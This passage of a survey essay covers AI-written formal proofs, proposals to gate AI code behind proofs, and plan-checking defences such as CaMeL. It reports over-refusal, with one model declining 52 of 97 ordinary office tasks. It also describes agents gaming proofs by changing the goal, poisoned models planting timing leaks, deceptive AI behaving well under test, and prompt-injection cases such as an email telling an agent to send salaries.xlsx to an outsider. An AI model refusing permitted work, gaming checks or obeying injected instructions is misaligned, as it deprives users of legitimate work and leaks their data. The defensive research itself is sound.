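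The theorems also concern a particular program. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that DeepMind compiled a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, so the proof doesn't cover group chats. Unlike a typical fuzz test, though, this program does the job most users care about.

To test the system, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. According to the German news report *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), the agents produced a machine-checked proof in both cases that the altered version was insecure. This is a good test of the specification, because a specification too weak to rule out the bugs would have allowed a proof of security instead. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

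The description of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), puts the proof's length at "over three million lines", while the technical report from the same day puts it at about 6.5 million. The second figure is probably better, since the technical report is more detailed and news reports agree with it.

The work took four weeks, according to Schock, and people had to review only about 1% of the code. According to the technical report, the proofs depend on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and the processor model. That is 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but more than five times the length of seL4's specification.

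### The harder case of x86

Most laptops and servers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is much larger and messier than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports the first published proof about a complete run of an x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 began the project in mid-September and released the proof on 30 October.

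The program is small, but glibc makes it complicated. Before a simple program reaches its main function, glibc executes about ten times as many different instructions as musl, the smaller C library in Anthropic's RISC-V programs. For example, musl's function for comparing two strings has 14 instructions, four of them branches. The version that glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, because programmers optimised it by hand to compare many characters at once.

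By the theorem, every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way, but the program may crash during start-up. The theorem assumes a particular processor model. It also assumes that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Like the RISC-V programs, this one has a single thread and includes its own copy of every library it uses.

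These projects are also limited to a checkable subset of programs, though a much less restrictive one than SPARK. The source code can be in any programming language, but the compiled program has to fit the model, so it can't use threads or load libraries as it runs.

### Proofs about the source code

An AI model can translate source code into a proof language and prove the translation, but that proof may not show that the source code is correct. For *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), Lahiri, at Microsoft Research, collected 103 correct Python programs and 103 faulty ones. An agent that was free to translate each program into Dafny and prove it "proved" 98% of the programs in each group.

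One of Lahiri's examples is a function that should add 1 to every number in a list and return the average. A faulty version adds 1 only to the total, so for the list 0, 0 it returns ½ instead of 1. An agent that is given the property to prove can translate the faulty function as if it were the correct one, and Dafny can't detect the mistranslation.

Lahiri's solution divides the work into stages and hides the goal from the agent that translates. The new system gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right. Most of the errors came from wrong assumptions about which inputs the program had to handle. A proof about the compiled program avoids the translation problem because the theorem contains the actual instructions.

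In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) deal with the same risk by testing. Their agents copy functions from CPython into Lean line by line, and run each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. A second agent then reviews the work. By November the agents had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

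A more thorough solution is to prove that the copy matches the original. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes proofs about a blockchain's rules for reserve balances. The team first proved properties of a simplified model, and later proved that the C++ function in the real software is equivalent to it. They found their first bug while modelling the design document, before anyone had written the code.

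Microsoft is rewriting parts of SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, in ordinary Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean so that others can prove the code correct as written. Aeneas follows fixed rules, so no AI agent can fix a bug during translation. Like the Move Prover, it relies on ownership rules, so it can usually represent the code as functions on plain values, without modeling memory.

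### Which costs have fallen

The effort of proving has fallen the most. At the seL4 team's pace of 15,000 lines per person-year, 6.5 million lines would take more than 400 person-years, while AlphaProof Code took four weeks. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because people would have written a much shorter proof. But even a human proof a tenth as long would take over 40 person-years.

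Reviewing has become a bigger share of the work. If two specialists read DeepMind's 26,000 trusted lines at 20 lines an hour, the pace assumed earlier for seL4's specification, they would need about 1,300 hours each, or roughly $220,000 of labour. That is far longer than four weeks, so either the assumed pace is too slow or people didn't read every line that carefully.

Programs can share part of this work. One model of the Arm instruction set can serve any number of programs, and each one that relies on it is another chance to find a mistake in it. AI can also help with the modelling. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a proof that a multi-core processor design that runs instructions out of order for speed behaves as its simpler specification allows. AI agents wrote most of the proof and noticed that one of the definitions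 allowed behaviour it shouldn't have. After one reorganisation of the code, people still compared about 500 lines of generated definitions with the originals by hand.

Specifying a program takes little work only when a ready-made specification is good enough. Anthropic and Theorem wrote no specifications for their 239 theorems, and most of those theorems cover little of what the libraries are meant to do. DeepMind wanted to prove that messages stay secret, so people had to help define what secrecy means.

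Keeping proofs up to date could take the most work in the long run. A proof about a compiled program applies to one exact file. If a programmer changes a line or uses a newer compiler, instructions move and registers change, and somebody has to run the agents again. Even raising the 64 MB limit means repeating the proof. Agents are good at repairing proofs, and the work needs little human time, but a library released monthly would need a new proof every month. Reusing proofs about shared components, such as the C standard library, would help, and Lim and colleagues list this as future work.

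### Whether restricted languages still help

Indirect evidence suggests that restricting code still makes proofs much cheaper. The best test would be to have the same agents prove the same property of two versions of a program, one in ordinary C and one in a checkable subset, and compare the costs. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

Memory safety is the clearest case. In safe Rust, the compiler checks most of the properties that the 180 million lines establish for C and C++ code, and it does so in minutes without any proof. The theorems go further in some ways, since safe Rust programs can still run forever or stop with an error. The alternative to proving an existing C library safe is therefore to translate it into Rust, and Bun's port suggests that AI can do this quickly too. But Bun's port still has thousands of unsafe blocks, and translation may change what a program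 does, whereas a proof requires changing the program only if it has a bug.

Staying close to the source also seems to keep proofs shorter. Andrews and Zhang's project has 613,318 lines of Lean for 4,071 functions, about as many lines as the Rocq proof for a single 18,000-instruction program. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different things, and Andrews and Zhang have to trust their copies of the functions. Simplicity matters in machine code as well. For glibc's string comparison, a prover has to deal with 316 instructions where 14 would do the same job.

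Anthropic had Claude prove things about old C libraries by working on the compiled programs, but for the new Python interpreter it had Claude write Rust and use Verus. This division seems sensible because the language of existing software is already fixed, while an AI model writing a new program can use whichever language makes the proof easiest.

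## Proposals that AI systems release only code with a proof

AI models can now write proofs as well as code, so people could refuse to run any AI-written program that comes without a proof. Several researchers have proposed such rules. Some mainly want fewer bugs. Others worry that a model might hide a vulnerability on purpose, and the most ambitious want to stop AI systems from harming people at all.

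### Proof as a replacement for code review

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that most companies don't prove their software correct because they expect bugs to cost less than proofs would, and users bear much of the cost of the bugs. Kleppmann argues that AI makes proofs much cheaper and also more useful, because a proof could replace human review of AI-written code. Kleppmann would rather run AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one, and imagines programmers no longer reading the generated code, just as they don't read a compiler's machine code.

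The comparison with compilers is a little too favorable, because a compiler's source code determines what the program should do, while a specification often leaves much of this open.

De Moura also argues that somebody who poisons a model's training data, or takes over the service that runs it, could put subtle security flaws into all the software the model writes and design them to pass the tests. For example, an encryption library might contain a branch that depends on a secret key, which would let an attacker learn the key by timing the program. Tests and reviewers would probably miss this, but an attempt to prove that the running time doesn't depend on the key would fail. Somebody has to ask for that proof, though. De Moura also thinks that the company selling the AI model shouldn't control the checker.

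### One safety property for every program

Writing a specification for each program takes expert work. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) proposes "proof-carrying code completions", which avoid most of that work. The user picks a safety property once, such as "never open a file outside the permitted folder", and the model must prove that every piece of code it writes has this property.

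The code can reach files only through a small set of functions, and the chosen property becomes a precondition of those functions:

```
Join(folder, name) returns path
  requires  name is not empty
  requires  name does not contain ".."
```

Kamran and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a function that adds a file name to the path /home/user/documents/. Its Python version would have accepted the name ../../../etc/passwd, which leads to the computer's list of user accounts because ".." in a file path means "go up one folder". When GPT-4 had to write in Dafny and satisfy the preconditions, its first attempt passed the verifier and cost about 11 cents.

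This was one easy task, and the researchers wrote the preconditions by hand. GPT-4 met them by giving its own function similar preconditions, so any code that calls that function must check the name. The rule about ".." does not cover symbolic links, which let a file in one folder point to a file in another.

A program can have the safety property and still do the wrong thing. Kamran and colleagues give an example from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. A programmer wanted a function that reads a public encryption key, and Copilot wrote one that returns the private key. The two keys are normally in the same folder, so a rule about which folders the program may read wouldn't catch the mistake.

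### Hardware that refuses unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to use proofs to control AI that is more intelligent than people. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. Their plan has three steps:

1. Researchers use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI turns these into ordinary code with proofs, while people stay in charge of the specifications.
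3. A global standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to run only code that comes with a proof. The riskier the code, the stricter the specification it has to meet.

They expect that the programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would help find the algorithms and proofs, and AI tools would translate what a network has learned into ordinary code.

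Secure hardware would apply the same rule to physical machines. A DNA synthesiser would need a proof of safety before making a sequence, and a drone would need one before taking off. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. They compare this to drug approval, except that the chips would enforce the rules automatically.

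### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a more general scheme. (Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors.) It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces the guarantee. In simplified notation, the guarantee is:

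```
for every world model M in the set:
    probability that the system, acting in M,
    violates the specification  ≤  ε
```

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification. If no one can find such a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation is acceptable, as is an estimate of it that becomes more reliable with more computation. The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where the modellers are unsure, it should allow for more outcomes than will actually occur.

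Suppose an AI model writes a controller for a water tank that holds 100 litres. According to the world model, water flows in at no more than 5 litres per second, and an open drain removes 6. The controller checks the level every two seconds and opens the drain if the tank contains more than 80 litres. The level can therefore reach at most 80 + 2 × 5 = 90 litres before the drain opens, so the tank never overflows.

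Now suppose a valve breaks and water flows in at 20 litres per second. The level could reach 80 + 2 × 20 = 120 litres, more than the tank holds. The proof is still correct, but it only covers a tank with a working valve.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer such guarantees to testing because tests are informative only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely and then have accidents because other drivers have learned to be more aggressive around it. A deceptive AI system might also recognize a test and behave well until the test ends.

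### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to apply these ideas. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", which blocks any output that lacks a guarantee. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced nine teams to work on such guarantees.

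ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised AI and moved the money to general tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed.

ARIA then moved its applications from physical systems to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original approach rested on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved false. Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the revised *Safeguarded AI* plan from May 2026, where she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

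ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, teams build and prove something for six weeks, an independent "red team" attacks it for a week, and the teams spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. By October, ARIA had funded eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code in Android devices. The first cycle was due to start in September, so it is too early to judge the results.

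The programme's earlier work was mostly theory and modelling. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models and specifications. Several of those projects have closed.

ARIA's programme, created to guarantee the safety of AI in the physical world, now concentrates on software, where formal verification already had its best results. ARIA abandoned the physical applications for reasons other than failed proofs.

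### Different aims need different proofs

| Aim | What the proof must establish | Where flaws come from | If the specification has a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer ordinary bugs | Memory safety, or whatever matters in that program | Honest mistakes | Some bugs remain |
| No smuggled vulnerabilities | The program does nothing an attacker could use, including leaking secrets through timing | A model, or somebody controlling it, that knows the specification | The attacker uses the gap |
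| No harm in the world | The program's effects on people are acceptable | Mistakes, attackers or the AI system's own plans | People may get hurt despite a valid proof |

A specification that rules out 99% of the ways a program could go wrong would eliminate nearly all ordinary bugs. But it may do very little to stop a model from deliberately planting a vulnerability, because the model can use the remaining 1%.

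It may therefore be better to limit what untrusted code can reach than to specify everything it should do. An image decoder that can only read one block of memory and write to another can't send anybody's passwords over the network, even if its author was malicious, but it could still produce the wrong picture.

### Testing the argument against the record

The case for requiring proofs rests on four premises:

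1. Checking a proof is cheap.
2. The checker doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the code.
3. The proved property captures what matters.
4. People can afford the restriction.

Checking a proof takes little computation, as the proofs about packet filters and eBPF programs showed. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for general mathematics that is only 300 lines of Python. Reading the statement that a proof establishes takes much longer, especially for a program as complicated as Signal's.

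A proof checker makes the author's motives irrelevant only if it has no exploitable bugs. People and AI models found bugs in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, so Kleppmann was too optimistic when he wrote in December 2025 that it was virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. Checking still protects well against honest mistakes, but an adversary has some chance of getting an invalid proof accepted.

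Trust in the model matters much more if it also writes the specification. AI agents have gamed proofs by changing what they had to prove, although De Moura claims that nobody can game a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro keep the specification under human control for this reason. Kleppmann would let AI translate between ordinary language and logic, and calls the risk of losing meaning manageable. It seems manageable only if somebody tests the translation.

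The weakest premise is that the proven property captures what matters. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a program that met this specification would still admit a thief with a stolen password. They also mention that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A program that correctly demanded this code would have met its specification.

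Even perfect software wouldn't prevent most of the cost of cybercrime. ARIA estimates that 30% to 40% of that cost comes from attacks that don't rely on phishing, other deception or a compromised supplier, and proofs about code can do little about the rest.

Affordability has improved the most. ARIA expects each team to have only two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or as much as £1.4 million over seven cycles, which is about half of a typical project's budget. Computing is therefore replacing some of the labour that made seL4 so expensive. Programmers also give up little speed by using SPARK or safe Rust, but giving up neural networks would be a far greater sacrifice.

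### Objections and replies

#### Nobody has a good enough model of the world

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a testing library that about a million programmers use, objects to the DNA proposal. He argues that proving a sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person might require simulating trillions of human cells for years.

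Engineers already use formal verification in physical systems, but for a narrower purpose than proving that the whole system will work. The Perseverance Mars mission team used it to look for design errors in the landing system's computer, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash either, although such a proof would be very valuable to their makers.

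One reply is that a safety proof doesn't need a precise simulation, because the model can be conservative. A DNA synthesiser could make only sequences on a list that biologists consider harmless. This would be much safer, but researchers could no longer use the machine to make most new vaccines or proteins. These false rejections would resemble the ones eBPF programmers face, but with far more at stake.

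Supporters of the proposals concede that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious difficulties, but they argue that AI is rapidly getting better at mathematics and that more powerful adversaries will make strong guarantees necessary. AI's progress in proof has been faster than most people expected. But even an AI system that could prove every provable statement would still need experiments to find out what an unknown protein does. Stronger adversaries would also make guarantees more valuable, but they wouldn't make them easier to obtain.

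#### A world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a proof about a world model doesn't solve the original problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches reality. It might be better to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

The two activities overlap, though. Anyone reading the water tank's model can see the limit of 5 litres per second and ask what happens if a valve breaks. Ammann also suggests a monitor that compares observations with the model while the system runs. A flow meter reading 8 litres per second would show that the guarantee no longer applied, perhaps in time to shut off the water. These checks are useful, but they make the proof one safety measure among several, which is less than Tegmark and Omohundro promised.

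#### The most useful AI systems are neural networks

Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. To get around this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose translating what the network has learned into ordinary code, but nobody seems to have done this for a large language model. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the resulting code could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

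Leaving the network unverified and checking only its output is more practical. Projects that use AI to write proved code already do this, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports it. But it doesn't make the network safe for other uses. Someone can take a model used only to write verified programs, ask it which action a robot should take next, carry out the answer, and repeat. That simple loop turns the model from a tool into an agent, and the proofs about its programs don't cover the robot's actions.

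#### Developers will leave if their rivals are faster

If one company insists on proofs and its rivals don't, the rivals may release their products sooner. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this with a global standard enforced by chips. Such a standard would need more international agreement than the gatekeepers did, and people already own powerful chips that run any code.

De Moura replies more optimistically that proofs will make developers faster by replacing months of testing. This is plausible in fields like aviation, where customers already demand expensive testing, but less convincing for phone apps whose developers would do little testing anyway.

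A proof can also make software faster, because programmers can optimise aggressively without fear of breaking something. Alcides Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an agent from the startup Harmonic proved that a faster version of a C arithmetic library is equivalent to the original. Fonseca also describes two other young companies that are using Lean to prove code correct, one for programs that run on graphics chips and the other for AI-written software. These companies are evidence that investors and founders expect a market, but not yet that ordinary customers will pay.

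### Where a requirement looks affordable now

The best candidates are small, have clear requirements, change slowly and protect many users:

| Component | What to prove | Reason to think it affordable | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsers, which read files and messages | No input makes them misuse memory or crash | Claude proved this for the fuzz tests of 123 libraries | Functions that the tests don't call |
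| Cryptography | The code matches a published standard and doesn't leak keys through timing | HACL* is in wide use, and the Signal proofs took four weeks | Stolen keys and broken ciphers |
| Small kernels | Programs can't interfere with each other | Agents verified xv6 for under $3,000 | Hardware faults and unproved drivers |
| Access rules | Only permitted users reach a resource | Amazon has verified its Cedar policy engine in Lean | Stolen passwords and badly chosen policies |

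*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes HACMS, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. The programme produced verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, that expert red teams couldn't break.

Access rules are an example of a specification that is short but not trivial. ARIA suggests verifying the software that manages a private network built with WireGuard, a tool for encrypted connections. One device may learn about another and connect to it only if the company's policy allows this. The rule has to stay true whenever somebody adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. If an employee's laptop is stolen, the company will remove it from the network, but other devices might still hold old settings that let it connect. A proof about the policy alone would not rule this out, so the specification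 has to cover these changes too.

A full specification looks much less practical for a website or an app whose requirements change every week, because somebody would have to revise it each time. Multithreaded programs also remain difficult to verify. A requirement to prove that an AI system won't harm anyone can't be met at present, because nobody can write the specification.

Most software is among these harder cases, but it could still meet a much weaker requirement. A rule that AI-written code must be memory-safe and open only permitted files would not require a separate specification for each program. Kamran and colleagues' method could enforce such a rule, although they have tested it on only one task.

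### Who would write and review the specifications

Who should write the specification depends on the component. For SSH, the protocol that engineers use to log in to distant servers, published internet standards already describe most of what the software should do, so a verification team mainly has to translate them into logic. For access rules, the organisation that runs the network should write the specification because it knows who should be allowed in.

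Deciding how much risk to accept is harder, because the people affected may disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues want limits on risk to come from collective deliberation, and part of ARIA's programme studies how to combine the preferences of different groups. De Moura points out that a formal specification for a voting system or a medical device contains value judgements. Publishing the specification makes those judgements visible but doesn't resolve disagreements about them.

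ARIA requires its teams to publish all their specifications and proofs for review. It planned to spend £2 million to £3 million of the £20 million, or 10% to 15%, on the red team. No organisation may both build a system and attack it. This is a sensible approach for AI-written code in general, because the model that wrote a program and the company that sells the model both have an incentive to overlook a gap.

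However, the red team has only one week per cycle to attack the work of several teams, although it can study their systems while they are building them. At the reading pace assumed earlier, one person would need about six weeks to review a specification as long as seL4's, the same amount of time the builders have to write the program and prove it.

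## Plans and actions written in checkable languages

AI agents send emails, move money and delete files as well as write code, and nobody can take back a sent email. An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions such as send_email with a few named arguments, so a checker can compare its calls with a policy, or list of rules. Several systems therefore make the model write its plan as a short program of tool calls, which a checker tests against the policy before anything runs. The policy covers which actions the agent may take and where data may go, so it doesn't need a mathematical model of the world.

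The usual threat is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in data that an agent will read. Most agents repeatedly choose an action, read the result and choose the next action, so anything they read can change what they do.

### An agent asked to send a file

Suppose Maya tells her agent, "Bruno emailed me today asking for a file. Send it to him." In the email, Bruno asks for q3-report.pdf, but he also quotes a message in which a stranger tells AI assistants to send salaries.xlsx to an outsider called Eve. An agent that reads the email before choosing its next action might follow the stranger's instruction.

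Instead, the model writes the whole plan before anything opens the email:

```
bruno = contacts("Bruno")
mail  = find_email(sender = bruno, date = today)
name  = extract(mail, "name of the file requested")
file  = open_file(name)
send_email(to = bruno, attach = file)
```

The extract step uses a second language model, which can read text but can't call tools. The policy has three rules:

1. The agent may call only these five tools.
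2. An email's recipient must come from Maya's contacts, never from text the agent has read.
3. A file may go only to people on its access list.

The checker can test the first two rules before the plan starts. It has to test the third just before the last step, because the file's name comes from the email.

| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| The email tells the agent to write to Eve | Nothing, because no step in the plan writes to Eve |
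| A misleading tool description makes the model add a step that writes to Eve | The checker rejects the plan under rule 2 |
| The email tricks the second model into returning "salaries.xlsx" | Rule 3 blocks the email, unless Bruno may read that file |
| Bruno asks for last year's report by mistake | The agent sends it |
| A thief has taken over Bruno's account | The agent sends the file to the thief |

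In the last two cases the agent takes only permitted actions and sends data only where it may go. The checker can't establish anything more, such as whether sending the file is a good idea or whether the person writing as Bruno really is Bruno.

### Checking the whole plan first

The computer scientist Erik Meijer proposed this approach in 2025 in *Guardians of the Agents*, which finds two simpler defences inadequate. An agent could ask the user to approve every tool call, but people soon get tired of this and click "Allow" without reading. A monitor could stop the agent when it breaks a rule, but by then the agent may already have read private emails or done some of the damage.

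In Meijer's design, the model writes its plan in JSON, a standard format for structured data. A policy names a source, such as the result of fetching emails, and a sink, such as the body of a message to an outside address. A tool that programmers already use to find security flaws then searches the plan for any path from the source to the sink. Meijer also suggests stronger checkers, such as Dafny, for plans that need a full specification. In two talks from 2026, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* and *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer argues that no agent should act until a checker has verified that its plan is safe.

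Specifying a plan's purpose is as tricky as specifying a program's. If a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, the obvious specification is that neither file exists afterwards. A plan that deletes every text file meets that specification, and is shorter than one that deletes the two files separately. The specification must also require that all other files stay where they are.

Planning researchers have checked plans against specifications since the 1990s, mostly in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). It describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards:

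```
(:action send
  :parameters   (?f - file ?p - person)
  :precondition (and (found ?f) (cleared ?p ?f))
  :effect       (has ?p ?f))
```

A plan validator is a program that starts with a list of facts. For each action in turn, it checks the precondition against the list, then adds the action's effects. If the list doesn't contain the fact that Bruno is cleared for the report, the validator rejects the plan at the send step. After the last action, it checks whether the plan has achieved its goal, which a policy about permitted actions doesn't cover.

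But the validator doesn't check whether the facts it is given are true. If Bruno left the company yesterday and nobody has updated the list, the validator still accepts the plan. PDDL also works best when actions have predictable effects, and nobody can write down the exact effect of sending a tactful reply. Sharma's *Introducing Interwhen* presents a related system from Microsoft Research that verifies an agent's reasoning while the agent is still running.

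### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

When Meijer made the proposal, nobody had formally measured how much planning ahead would affect an agent's usefulness. Much of the evidence since then concerns CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain that CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the plan in Python. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but can't call sensitive tools. A special interpreter runs the plan, records the sources of each value, and checks the policy at every tool call. In the example, it would label the file's name as coming from Bruno's email, and anything computed from the name would inherit the label.

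Tracking sources is harder than it sounds. Consider two lines of a plan:

```
urgent = False
if "today" in mail:  urgent = True
```

If the email doesn't contain "today", the second assignment never runs. The value False then looks as if it came from the plan, although it depends on the email. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, other researchers found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind.

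CaMeL's protection lowered task success considerably at first. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they quote its developers' figures. Without attacks, an undefended agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 83.0% of the tasks, and CaMeL with the same model completed 53.6%. When the tasks contained attacks, the undefended agent obeyed 58% of the attacks and completed 50% of the tasks. CaMeL obeyed none of the attacks and completed slightly more of the tasks, 54.5%.

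CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured CaMeL's running times at 10 to 100 times those of an undefended agent, on two older models. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing long programs, running them in a restricted interpreter, rewriting them after errors, and making extra calls to the quarantined model. Both papers present rival defences, but *ToolFence*'s explanation is plausible.

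Bhagwatkar and colleagues also describe a rival method, which uses a language model to remove suspicious text from whatever the agent reads. It too stopped every attack in the benchmark, and the agent still completed 74% of the tasks. However, such a filter can't guarantee protection against stronger attacks, and the researchers say the benchmark's attacks are weak.

Newer models cope better with the restriction. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, tested teams of agents in which a lead agent gives jobs to specialists. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks, first with ordinary agents and then with CaMeL in each agent:

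| Model | Industrial tasks, ordinary | Industrial tasks, CaMeL | Office tasks, ordinary | Office tasks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The office results for Claude Fable 5 exclude the 52 of 97 tasks that it refused to do even without an attack. Its loss of 21 points on the industrial tasks shows that a strong model doesn't always adapt well.

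The teams had a security problem that a single agent doesn't have. In one test, a database of job applicants contained an instruction to email their details to an outsider. The lead agent treated the text as untrusted data, but then pasted a summary of it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the outsider. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in these tests worked this way. The average success rate of attacks was 12.9% against ordinary agents and 0.2% against CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues reduced it to zero by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately.

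### Planning before reading

Most of CaMeL's failures in these tests occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a result showed that the agent needed an extra step that wasn't in the plan. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the plan continued unchanged.

Some tasks can't be planned ahead. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening an inbox, finding the email from the boss and doing whatever it says. The user has asked the agent to take instructions from an email, so a system that forbids this can't do the job. An earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on shopping sites, forums and similar websites, found no tasks of this kind. But benchmark writers need tasks with a definite right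 answer, so real users probably make such requests more often.

For tasks that can be planned, the restriction needn't make an agent less successful. Chow and colleagues built Baya, which writes a Python program for each web task without looking at the live site. It completed 77.8% of 581 tasks. An ordinary agent with the same kind of access to the websites' functions completed 66.7%, and one that could only use a browser completed 55.1%. On a separate security benchmark, no attacks succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% succeeded against the ordinary agent with the same access and 25.5% against the browser-only agent. Part of Baya's advantage may come from extra work, since it tests each program on simulated data and repairs any that fail. It took an average of 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent with the same access.

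Baya also needed a lot of preparation. A model can plan blind only if it knows exactly what each function does, and the websites' own documentation was often wrong or incomplete. One shop's documentation said product options could be left out, but adding clothes to the basket failed unless the program chose a size and colour. The researchers, who haven't automated this work, inspected each site by hand, wrote down such rules, and built functions for anything that worked only through the browser.

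Controlling a whole computer by looking at the screen is harder still, because the plan has to allow for every window and pop-up that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such tasks. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unrestricted agents, although some small models did better with a plan than without.

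An attacker can target any of these branches. A typical plan might tell the agent to close any cookie banner it sees. An attacker can put a fake banner in an advertisement, so that clicking on it opens a malicious site. The attacker has only triggered an action that was already in the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, which defends against this by checking the requests that an agent sends to websites and tools. The paper leaves open how to check the meaning of free text, or effects hidden behind a request that looks valid.

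### Does a strict format harm reasoning?

A checker can read a plan only if it follows a strict format, and researchers once thought such formats made models reason worse. In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models did worse on maths problems and word puzzles when they had to reason inside JSON. The company dottxt, which makes software for enforcing formats, replied that the comparison was unfair because the conditions differed in more than the format.

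In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across six freely downloadable models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Enforcing the format, by blocking every token that would break it, lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Letting the model think freely first and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Three recent commercial models lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format, though one did much worse when the software enforced formats other than JSON.

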